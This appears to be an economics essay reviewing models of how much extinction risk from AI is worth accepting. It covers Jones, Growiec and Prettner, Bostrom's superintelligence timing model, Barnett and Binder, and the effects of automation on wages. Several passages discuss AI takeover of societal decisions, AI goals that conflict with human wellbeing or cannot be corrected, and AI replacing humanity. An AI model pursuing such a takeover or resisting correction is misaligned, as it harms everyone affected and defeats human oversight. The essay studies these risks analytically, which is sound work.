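Suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out to be weak, in which case it is harmless and growth stays at 2 percent. Otherwise it is powerful, raises growth to 10 percent and has an 8 percent chance of killing everyone. At γ = 2 this is a bad gamble, even though the overall extinction risk of 4 percent is below the 4.9 percent limit. That limit is the highest risk worth accepting when 10 percent growth is certain. Here people get that growth only if AI is powerful, and in that case the risk is 8 percent. A supporter of acceleration mismatches growth and risk in the same way by taking the growth forecast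 from people who expect superintelligence and the risk estimate from people who expect a useful chatbot.

Growiec and Prettner build the connection into their model of transformative AI, which they define as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They multiply the probabilities of four steps: that such AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over the main decisions in society (p₂), that its goals conflict with human wellbeing from the start (p₃), and that its goals are good at first but nobody can correct them when they go wrong later (p₄). The chance of catastrophe is

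p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each of the four probabilities is 50 percent, the result is 19 percent. Without a takeover, the model has no extinction risk from AI, but it also has no explosive growth, because slow human decisions hold the economy back. As in the weak-links argument, keeping people in charge lowers growth, but here it also lowers the risk, so nobody can assume both full growth and human control that removes the risk. The model probably separates the two cases too sharply, since people could misuse powerful AI without any takeover, as Growiec and Prettner acknowledge.

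### How risk-averse should the planner be?

Growiec and Prettner find a much lower acceptable risk than Jones does. In their main example, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent, and AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. The planner accepts at most a 0.28 percent risk of immediate extinction. If AI were certain to end humanity later, the planner would go ahead only if extinction was at least 196 years away. If the danger kept growing with consumption, the planner would never go ahead. Growiec and Prettner conclude that with γ above 1, a planner would avoid transformative AI in nearly every scenario unless it was almost completely safe.

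Growiec and Prettner's largest acceptable risk of 0.28 percent results more from how they measure wellbeing than from the planner's dislike of risk. Jones sets his utility function so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead set wellbeing to zero at a minimum subsistence level, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At γ = 1.5, people would then already have 99.5 percent of the wellbeing that infinite wealth could give them, so growth could add almost nothing. A year of life would be worth about 430 times a year's consumption, or roughly 20 million dollars for an American, which is more than ten times the highest value that US regulators use. With Jones's value of six and all their other assumptions unchanged, the largest acceptable risk is about 16 percent.

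The results for log utility don't have this problem, and they still favour caution when the danger can be removed. The planner accepts a 45 percent risk if the only alternative is to give up transformative AI. But the same planner would pay 87.5 percent of all consumption, every year forever, to get rid of a 10 percent risk. The planner would pay this much because consumption is growing by 30 percent a year, so people would be back to their original standard of living in about seven years. For the same reason, the planner would accept a delay of about eight years if it removed the risk completely.

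Researchers disagree about the value of γ. Growiec and Prettner cite studies of how people save and take risks, most of which put γ above 1. Lashkari gets lower values from studies of what people pay for safety. In those studies, the value of a life rises by between 0.5 and 1 percent when income rises by 1 percent. With Jones's utility function, that percentage equals γ + 1/v, and 1/v is about 0.17, so γ is between roughly 0.3 and 0.8, a range in which wellbeing has no ceiling.

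But such low values have implications that hardly anyone would accept. In Jones's first model, γ = 0.5 implies that society should never switch the AI off, even at a hazard of 2 percent a year, because the survivors' wellbeing grows faster than the chance of survival shrinks towards zero. The payments for safety come from people whose incomes differ by modest amounts, so they are better evidence about a doubling of income than about a 55-fold rise. They still show that γ = 2 isn't a safe default, and that people may gain more from growth than the lower rows of Jones's table imply. People on low incomes also have more to gain from growth than the average American in his calculation.

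Houlden mentions another objection to the ceiling, Philip Trammell's point that new products change what money can buy. Someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago couldn't buy antibiotics or a flight to another continent, so the ceiling may rise as technology improves. If AI raised it at once from 7 to 8 units in Jones's example, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 would go from 7.1 percent to about 19 percent. However, a slower economy would presumably invent many of the same products later, which would make the difference smaller.

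### How much to spend on safety

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much society should spend to make it less dangerous. He first compares AI to COVID-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of the people it threatened and led Americans to give up about 4 percent of GDP. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. US agencies value an average life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger lies within the next 20 years, this amount equals about 5 percent of GDP a year over that period.

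This is what people would pay to remove the risk entirely, but spending might not remove much of it. Jones's main example therefore starts with a 1 percent risk and assumes that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. With γ at 2 and no weight on future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the best policy is to spend 29.5 percent.

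Nobody knows how well safety spending works, so Jones repeats the calculation 10 million times with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs, but zero in 33 percent. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. In the main example, the best amount would be zero if the initial risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

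The average is less informative than it looks, because it depends on a range of effectiveness that Jones simply assumed. His more modest conclusion is stronger. In the October 2025 talk, he said it was easy to justify spending 100 billion dollars a year on safety, or a third of 1 percent of US GDP. He also asked whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety, since the companies that build AI don't bear the risk they create for everyone else.

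Supporters of acceleration could accept all of this and argue that society should spend money on safety instead of slowing AI down. Lashkari questions whether the two can be separated, because most proposals for reducing catastrophic risk would also affect how AI develops. Requiring thorough testing before a model is released, for example, costs money and takes time. If the most effective safety measures work partly by slowing development, the willingness to pay that Jones calculates also implies a willingness to accept slower development.

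### Extinction and separate deaths

For the planner in Jones's model, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is no different from the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person has a 10 percent chance of dying in both cases. Only the total risk of death counts, so fewer deaths from cancer can offset a higher chance of death from AI. This is why better medicine can make up for so much extinction risk in the model.

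Jones notes that many people would treat extinction differently from individual deaths, and that doing so could lower his cutoffs for acceptable extinction risk. Lashkari raises the same question. Growiec and Prettner argue that the two differ because families and societies can recover from individual deaths by having children, but nobody can recover from extinction. They cite work in evolutionary theory which finds that natural selection favours more aversion to a shared danger than to an equal danger that strikes people separately.

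Jones's model leaves out population recovery because it assumes births are a fixed share of the population. If a tenth of the people die, births also fall by a tenth, and the population is a tenth smaller at every later date than it would otherwise have been. Real populations can recover, as Europe's did after the Black Death.

The largest acceptable risk is the gain from AI divided by the loss from extinction, so counting extinction as twice as bad halves every limit. At γ = 2, the limit for 10 percent growth falls from 4.9 percent to 2.4 percent, or from 29 percent to 14.5 percent if AI also halves deaths. Because 14.5 percent is still above AI researchers' median estimates of the danger, doubling the weight of extinction doesn't defeat the medical version of the argument. But a planner who gives full weight to everyone who might otherwise be born could count extinction as far more than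 twice as bad.

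## Lives saved now, and the claims of future generations

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by contrast, takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. His argument is almost entirely about longer lives and pays little attention to income. Jones found that longer lives can justify much more extinction risk than higher consumption can. On Bostrom's figures, people alive today should accept a surprisingly large chance of dying in exchange for superintelligence, though it should often be delayed somewhat first.

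### A risky operation

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, not to Russian roulette as its opponents sometimes do. A patient with severe heart disease can refuse a bypass operation and live with a small daily risk of death that adds up over time. The operation carries a much larger risk at once, but if it succeeds the patient gains many healthy years. Bostrom thinks humanity is in a similar position. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else will follow within decades.

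His first model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

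(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent.

The limit is so high because Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would nearly abolish ageing. If it raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 percent. It would be 67 percent if life also became twice as good, and 93 percent if ten times as good.

Bostrom also treats death as the worst possible result. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that superintelligence might instead leave large numbers of people in permanent servitude to whoever controls it. If a failed launch counted as minus 1,400 good years of life instead of zero, the limit would fall from 97 to about 49 percent. Bostrom warned in the comments against calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable". He meant the model to show only that launching raises life expectancy at any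 risk below that level.

### When to launch

Few people want to give up superintelligence forever, so Bostrom's more useful question is how long to wait. Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but people die in the meantime.

Let p be the current risk that a launch would kill everyone, and suppose safety research reduces it at a rate r. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. Another year of waiting lowers the risk by r × p. It also means that a share m₀ of people die, each of whom had a chance of 1 − p of a very long life. The survivors do get one more ordinary year before they take the gamble, but compared with 1,400 years this is worth only m₁. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the two sides are equal:

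r × p + m₁ = m₀ × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Bostrom's appendix solves the same condition for time. Starting from a risk of p₀, the best wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln(p₀ / p*)

or zero if p₀ is already below p*.

With 40 years of life left on average, m₀ is 2.5 percent, and m₁ is 0.07 percent. If researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, p* is about 19 percent. A starting risk of 50 percent then justifies waiting 9.4 years, which matches Bostrom's table. About a fifth of the people alive at the start die during the wait. Waiting still raises life expectancy from 700 years with an immediate launch to about 910, because the later launch is much safer.

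The next table sets Bostrom's waiting times beside the launch thresholds that the formula gives.

| Risk removed each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20 percent | Wait if it starts at 50 percent | Wait if it starts at 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 93 percent | none | none | none |
| 1 percent | 69 percent | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10 percent | 19 percent | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
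| 50 percent | 3.4 percent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 1.0 percent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favor an early launch. If researchers remove only 1 percent of the risk each year, a year of waiting lowers a 50 percent risk by half a percentage point. Ordinary deaths over that year outweigh the gain in safety, so it makes sense to launch immediately despite the risk. If researchers remove 90 percent a year, the risk is nearly gone within two years, and waiting longer adds little safety. From a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when researchers remove roughly 8 percent of the risk each year.

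One reader recalculated Bostrom's table and found a mistake. For a starting risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4. Another reader complained that the lifespan of 1,400 years was arbitrary and that a million would make an immediate launch best in almost every case. Bostrom agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary. But the objection is wrong about the timing model. There, even an infinite lifespan would raise the threshold only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent, because a longer life makes success more valuable but also makes it more important not to ruin the attempt.

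The choice of 2.5 percent for m₀ matters far more. Bostrom gets it by assuming that everyone has the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. In reality, deaths are concentrated among the old, and about 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), or 0.8 percent of the world's 8 billion. The model therefore overstates the deaths from a short delay about threefold. The threshold formula still works if m₀ is the actual death rate at the time of the decision. At 1 percent, which allows for some ageing of the present population, the threshold falls from 19 to about 8 percent, and the wait when starting from a 50 percent risk rises from 9 years to about 17.

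Smaller medical gains also favour waiting. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the death rate Bostrom uses gives a threshold of about 6 percent and a wait of more than 19 years. His results therefore favour speed partly because he is optimistic about medicine and partly because a simplification exaggerates how many people would die soon.

### Discounting and better lives

The calculation so far counts a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Many people care less about distant years, so Bostrom adds a discount rate. At 3 percent a year, most of those 1,400 years count for little while the risk of dying at launch counts almost in full, so the best wait in the main example rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years. Discounting has a much larger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching, where it lowers the highest risk worth taking from 97 to 44 percent.

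Discounting can also favor an earlier launch. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, an impatient person wants it to start soon. With the same 3 percent rate, the best wait is 6.7 years if life becomes twice as good and 4.1 years if it becomes ten times as good. Improvement beyond that makes little difference. Even if life became infinitely good, launching would be justified only once the risk had fallen to 34 percent, because the better life would be after the launch, the more valuable it is to improve the odds of reaching it.

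Bostrom then assumes that people are averse to gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. Using estimates from health economics, he sets γ at 0.26, here applied to years of life instead of consumption. If life also becomes twice as good, this modestly lengthens the wait, from 6.7 to 8.4 years. Launching then still carries about a 21 percent risk of death, which is a very large gamble.

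### Fast to AGI, then a short pause

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once AGI exists, followed by diminishing returns. Before then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterward, they can test the real system in confinement and use it to help with the research. Amodei's case for pacing has a similar premise, that researchers can learn things from capable models that they couldn't learn from weak ones.

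In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI would normally arrive in five years, and safety work removes 5 percent of the risk each year until then. The rate rises to 70 percent a year for about four months after AGI arrives, then falls to 25 percent for the next year and 5 percent or less after that. So five years of work before AGI cuts the risk by 23 percent, while the first 1.3 years of work with the finished system cuts it by 48 percent.

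If the risk starts at 20 percent and governments could bring AGI forward at will, the best plan is to build it immediately, then wait 1.3 years before launching it. The risk at launch would be about 10 percent. Waiting five years for AGI and launching without a pause would be slower and more dangerous, with a risk of about 15 percent. This is what Bostrom means by "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the risk starts at 80 percent, the best launch date is more than two years after AGI would have arrived anyway.

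He chose these rates only to illustrate the idea. If researchers could learn nearly as much from today's models, there would be less reason to hurry towards AGI. The plan also depends on the pause happening. In the scenario above, building AGI immediately and skipping the pause would mean launching at the full 20 percent. In his newsletter *Import AI 445*, Anthropic co-founder Clark mentions the worry that this is like trying to catch a falling knife, where acting a moment too early or too late is disastrous.

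Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause by whichever developer is ahead, because it needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. He notes that the leading developers are only months apart. At the rates he assumes, a pause of six to nine months would cut the risk by more than a third. That is as long as the lead over China that Sacks estimated. A government moratorium could last longer, but Bostrom worries that it might exempt the military or become permanent. A strictly enforced treaty could prevent secret military projects, but development could not continue anywhere if the ban outlived its purpose.

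Bostrom would also rather base the launch decision on tests than fix a date in advance. In another model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and the chance that it fails each test equals its risk at the time. Repeated passes bring the launch forward, and repeated failures delay it. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years. He adds that tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

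Better medicine developed without superintelligence would also justify a longer pause. In one scenario with a 50 percent starting risk, the justified pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 if ordinary deaths fell to the 0.07 percent level before the launch, or to almost 15 with a lower discount rate. One commenter criticised Bostrom for modelling safety progress in detail without estimating how likely such medicine is. Bostrom answered that progress on ageing has been slow but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to make any pause as late as possible.

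### A decade for one point, or a year for ten

Barnett makes a similar argument in terms of deaths. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die during that decade from diseases and ageing that AI might have cured.

Both judgements follow from arithmetic if all lives count equally and AI would prevent nearly every death. One percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. At the current death rate, about 620 million people would die during a decade's delay, which is fewer than Barnett's figure but still almost eight times as many. During a one-year delay, 62 million would die, far fewer than the 800 million expected deaths from ten points of risk.

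The break-even point is about 0.8 percentage points of risk for each year of delay. Jones's model gave a similar figure, 0.64 points, for AI that halves the death rate. If AI could prevent only half of all deaths, Barnett's break-even point would fall to 0.4. His two examples are therefore easy cases, and most of the dispute is about delays that would lower the risk by roughly half a point to two points a year. Barnett favours acceleration because he believes that extinction is very unlikely and that delay would hardly reduce the danger.

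Counting deaths in this way treats a cure that comes too late as equivalent to a killing. In the LessWrong discussion, one critic called delayed medicine a forgone benefit, not a harm. People sue a factory whose pollution causes cancer, but not a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure. A supporter of acceleration replied that a government ban is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head. Even if that is right, the distinction between causing a death and failing to prevent one doesn't favour acceleration, because a company whose AI kills people who never agreed to the risk is much like the factory. Anyone who thinks causing a death is worse therefore has a reason to give that danger extra weight.

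### The people who would never be born

Bostrom himself made the best-known argument on the other side in "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper about everyone who might live if humanity spread through space, which could be more than 10^23 people. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose about 1 percent of those lives. One percentage point of extinction risk would lose as many in expectation, because extinction would prevent all of them. A delay of a few years or decades hardly matters compared with that risk.

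In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström cites a 2013 paper in which Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. This implies at least 10^16 future lives. With 10^16 future lives, Barnett's ten-year delay, if it lowered existential risk by one percentage point, would save an expected 100 trillion lives and lose fewer than a billion.

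Binder's "A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk" (2021), which Bostrom cites, turns this view into a timing rule. Binder asks only whether humanity survives to realise its potential, so ordinary deaths drop out. Delay is dangerous because something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, might destroy humanity first. This is state risk, which accrues with the time spent at a given level of technology. Launching superintelligence carries a transition risk, which comes from the step itself. The formula for the launch threshold is almost the same as before:

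p* = λ / (λ + r)

If the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, λ, is 0.1 percent and safety improves by 10 percent a year, the threshold is about 1 percent. Bostrom's threshold for the same rate of progress is 19 percent. If the starting risk is 50 percent, the best wait is almost 40 years instead of nine.

Much of the disagreement about timing therefore depends on which deaths count as harms of waiting. Binder's rule still favours launching superintelligence eventually, however dangerous it is, if the background risk never falls towards zero, because humanity would otherwise be certain to die out at some point. Binder points out that governments and companies care more about their own survival than humanity's. A government with a 1 percent yearly chance of being destroyed in a war would launch at a risk of 9 percent. Sharing a safety technique could backfire if it made superintelligence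 just safe enough for such a government to launch it.

A person can want a longer delay than Bostrom's model gives without accepting astronomical numbers. One commenter reran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19 to about 6 percent. People still expect to live for about 1,000 years. Across all of Bostrom's combinations of risk and progress, the wait grows by at least four years. The longer wait doesn't reduce risk at all if safety never improves, and reduces it only a little if safety improves extremely slowly or so fast that the danger would soon be gone anyway. At a moderate rate, like the 10 percent here, it reduces risk a lot, because life expectancy falls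 only slowly in the years after the best launch date.

### If AI replaces humanity

Barnett has two replies to the argument from future generations. First, nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. Experts disagree about what a housing law will do in twenty years, and almost nobody would support a disastrous war because of its supposed benefits in the distant future. He thinks AI policy should likewise give most weight to effects people can foresee. Second, he objects to any moral view that treats 8 billion living people as negligible.

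This is a good reason to distrust precise figures such as 10^23, but a weaker reason to ignore extinction, whose effects are unusually predictable in one respect. As Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote to Bostrom in the comments, a country can be sure it won't exist in the future if everyone in it is dead.

Barnett's second and more original reply is that the argument in "Astronomical Waste" applies best to something like a giant asteroid, which could leave the Earth with no intelligent life. If AI killed everyone, the AI systems would presumably survive, and they might build a civilisation and spread through space. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be terrible for the 8 billion people alive now, but the universe would still contain intelligent life. On this view, the loss would be 8 billion lives, which people should weigh against the billions that AI might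 save.

The reply doesn't cover every way that AI could cause extinction. Someone might use AI to design a virus that killed everyone at a time when no AI system could carry on without humans. The reply also assumes that the AI civilisation would have value. Bostrom once described a possible future with advanced technology but no conscious beings to enjoy it as "a Disneyland without children". AI systems might also be conscious but suffer, or want things that no human would recognise as worthwhile.

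Barnett answers that the worry about consciousness treats biological brains as special without justification. Even granting the worry, he thinks supporters of delay have more to prove. If AI will eventually run the world anyway, a delay improves the distant future only if it permanently changes what kind of AI does so. That is a fair demand, and a pause that only postponed the same outcome wouldn't meet it. But a delay could meet it if the extra time let people give AI better goals or keep control of it, since a civilisation's first goals might influence everything it did later.

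The numbers make it hard for the second reply to succeed without help from the first. Suppose an AI civilisation would on average have a fraction s of the value of humanity's future, and that this future contains 10^16 lives. Extinction then loses

8 billion + (1 − s) × 10^16

lives' worth of value. If s is 0.99, the second term is 100 trillion. To make it smaller than the first, s would have to be above 0.999999. Someone might believe that an AI civilisation is as likely to be better than a human one as worse, so that s is exactly 1 on average, but nobody has shown this. Barnett therefore needs his first reply, that such enormous numbers shouldn't guide policy at all.

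Even if he is right about both, everyone alive today would still be dead, and a successful AI civilisation would do nothing for them. His reply therefore removes the astronomical part of the loss but leaves 8 billion deaths. A supporter of acceleration still has to show that the risk is small or that a delay would barely reduce it.

### What people alive today want

Many of Bostrom's critics think he also misjudges the interests of the living. Jan Kulveit wrote in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that besides long and pleasant lives, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children does favour a later launch, but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, and in the paper he suggests that the two roughly cancel out. That may be true of family ties, but nothing comparable balances the wish that humanity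 should continue. Bostrom conceded that this wish needed its own analysis, which he had put off.

Habryka was harsher, comparing the paper to advice for someone who wants to avoid death and doesn't care how many others die for it. He also argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way whenever someone offered them a small chance of immortality, they would have gambled everything, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. If ten generations in a row had accepted a 19 percent risk of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving would have been about 12 percent.

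Another participant defended the person-affecting view against the charge of selfishness, noting that some people who devote much of their lives to helping others sincerely hold it. They doubt that creating new happy people is as important as helping those who already exist. One can hold this view and still reject Bostrom's calculation, for instance by counting living people's hopes for humanity among their interests.

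The two sides also disagreed about how much ordinary people and governments care about the future. Habryka imagined that everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. He was confident that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, although on Bostrom's assumptions nobody alive loses anything. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on things like storing nuclear waste, and leave large debts to later generations. A commenter on his side cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which most people, when asked without further explanation, didn't consider extinction uniquely bad. In the same study, many more did when asked to think about the long-term consequences. People seem to care somewhat about humanity's future, which would be enough to lengthen Bostrom's delays considerably.

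One commenter discussed a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, the first model gives the same result for a 97 percent chance of killing everyone as for the certain death of 97 percent of humanity. Most people would find the second option monstrous, yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing a random group may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes even when everyone faced the same risk. Those differences are real, but they don't explain why the gamble would be acceptable.

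Häggström accuses Bostrom of encouraging people to rush while leaving himself able to reply, when they object, that he only worked out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does write that his analysis supports no particular policy, and he told commenters that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He sees it as one part of a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories share influence over a decision. But the paper also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without that qualification, and it ends with a slogan about moving quickly. Häggström has some reason to fear that policymakers will remember the slogan without the assumptions behind it.

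Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, an omission he finds shockingly elitist. Unlike a patient who can refuse an operation, people cannot opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Häggström thinks that requiring unanimous agreement would amount to a ban, so he proposes a solid majority of the world's population as the minimum. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom, answering a related criticism from Kulveit, said that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. He added that the actual decision process will probably not be very legitimate, so the practical question is how different people should try to influence it.

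## Who would receive the gains and who would bear the risk

In Bostrom's comparison with surgery, the patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit. With AGI, everyone would bear the risk of extinction, but most of the extra income might go to people who own chips, robots and land. People who live on their wages might gain much less, or even lose, and those whose incomes didn't grow would have little reason to accept the risk for the sake of 10 percent annual growth.

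### What automation does to wages

Workers' total pay equals output multiplied by labour's share of income, so it falls only if that share shrinks faster than output grows. According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), the US labour share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. Average pay still rose, because output grew by much more. The paper estimates that further automation would raise average wages again, though perhaps with more inequality.

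*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes an AGI scenario in which output eventually grows by 18 percent a year. After ten years at that rate, output would be 5.2 times as large. Workers' total pay would be lower than at the start only if their share of output had fallen below about 11 percent, which can happen in models of full automation.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computers improve, machines take over harder tasks. The table applies the paper's production function to an economy with one worker. It assumes that the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, that technology is otherwise constant, and that a machine does as much as a person at any task it can do. Without any machines, the worker would earn 1.

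| Share of tasks machines can do | Machines per worker | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 4 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80 percent |
| 70 percent | 4 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42 percent |
| 80 percent | 4 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20 percent |
| 80 percent | 8 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 33 percent |
| 100 percent | 8 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 11 percent |

With four machines per worker, going from 50 to 80 percent automation raises output by more than half and cuts the wage by about 60 percent. Wages are high while many essential tasks need people. Once few such tasks remain, there are more than enough people to do them, and a worker is worth no more than a machine. Doubling the number of machines makes human work scarce again, and the wage recovers to 2.8. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. Under full automation, no task needs a person,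 so the wage is 1 however many machines there are.

In one set of simulations, if full automation takes 20 years, wages rise at first and collapse before the end. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In another scenario, machines take over a lot of work at once but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages also collapse in that scenario, but they start growing again around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. That recovery would come too late for many workers in their late fifties.

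In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) argues that workers' total pay would never fall below its level before AGI, even though labour's share of income would fall towards zero as computing power grows. Once AI can do a job, the wage for it can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to do it. But a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. A competitive economy wouldn't pay them less than that, because moving them to the zone would then increase total output.

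The two results are compatible, because the wage in the table also never falls below 1 and only declines from a peak that partial automation created. Restrepo's floor is the total pay in an economy that uses no computing power. Today's workers already benefit from a great deal of computing power, so they could lose a lot before reaching that floor. Restrepo also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If land is scarce too, the zone without AI has to compete for it with a much richer economy. Restrepo answers that wages and income from land would still rise in total, though this would benefit a farmer who owns a field more than a tenant.

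Other assumptions can help or hurt workers. When Korinek and Suh let machines do research, better technology raises the value of everyone's work, and wages eventually grow very fast even while labour's share of income declines. When they instead add a fixed input such as minerals, with a 10 percent share of income, wages peak after about ten years even though some tasks always need people. They expect both forces to matter but don't combine them in one model. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if machines can never do some essential physical task in a Cobb-Douglas economy, labour keeps a constant share of income, so wages rise as fast as output.

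Short of full automation, the effect on workers depends largely on how easily AI can replace them. In the model from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI always raises output per worker. If AI is a fairly good substitute for labour, wages rise but labour's share of income falls. If it is a nearly perfect substitute, both fall.

Average wages can also hide losses. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) shows that total pay can shrink because there are fewer jobs, even if pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. If half of all jobs disappeared and the rest paid 20 percent more, the average wage would rise, but workers as a group would earn 40 percent less.

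### Could growth reach people who own no capital?

Lower wages needn't make people poorer if the things they buy get cheaper. Suppose a household spends half its income on food, rent and energy, and AI makes everything else 80 percent cheaper. Its usual purchases would cost 40 percent less, so it could lose 40 percent of its income and live as well as before. But Korinek points out that land, energy and raw materials are harder to multiply than robots, so housing, energy and food may become relatively more expensive. If they cost 50 percent more, the same household could lose only 15 percent of its income without becoming worse off.

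Medical advances might spread more widely than income. A discovery, once made, can help everyone, and many drugs cost little to produce. Korinek notes that patents can still put treatments out of reach, and suggests that societies may want to reconsider intellectual property rules if AI makes invention much faster.

Taxation is the most direct way to share the gains. Korinek argues that a "small sliver" of the extra output could compensate everyone whose work loses value, so that nobody ends up worse off. The share needed would shrink as the economy grew, so compensation could be very expensive when workers first need it. Replacing everything American workers earn would take about 58 percent of output today. With 18 percent annual growth, paying them the same amount would take 36 percent of output after three years, which is about when wages collapse in the faster simulation. It would take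 11 percent after ten years and 2 percent after 20.

Governments raise much of their revenue by taxing work, and that revenue would shrink if AGI replaced workers, just as more people needed help. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns. Either would require governments to collect money from the owners of AI, who would by then receive most of the economy's income and might have the political influence to resist. Korinek also expects the politics to be hard. These difficulties support creating the necessary institutions before AGI arrives.

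Workers may also lose some economic leverage. As long as automation depends partly on their savings, a collapse in pay reduces the money available for further automation. Edhan and Hellman call the point at which this dependence ends "automation breakaway". After that point, savings from the income of machines and their owners are enough to fund further automation, even if workers have nothing left to save.

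International transfers are harder still. A US universal income could support a former call-centre worker in Texas but not one in Manila. If most AI companies and data centres are in a few rich countries, poor countries will have little income from AI to tax. They could still benefit from cheaper goods and medicines, but using taxes to share the gains with the world's poor would require redistribution between countries on a far larger scale than has ever existed.

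Slowing automation is another way to protect wages, and Korinek and Suh calculate how much output it would sacrifice. In their 20-year scenario, a planner who cares only about wage growth lets automation run at its natural pace for 14 years and then holds it back. Wages keep growing exponentially, but the economy loses a little output at first and eventually almost everything it could have produced. Taxing the gains would sacrifice far less output, provided that someone can collect the tax and pay it out.

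### Early evidence from call centres

Call-centre work is a useful early case, because chatbots can do some of it and millions of people in poorer countries depend on it. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that the number of call-centre workers worldwide is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. From 2009 until two years ago, the number never fell year over year, but it has now done so for eight quarters in a row, with the steepest fall in the latest quarter.

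The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move in line with other white-collar work, but since ChatGPT's launch it has stalled or fallen while other white-collar work has kept growing. Of the call-centre workers in these countries who change occupation, only 10.8 percent move into technical support, customer success (helping clients use a product), or software and data, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half move into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

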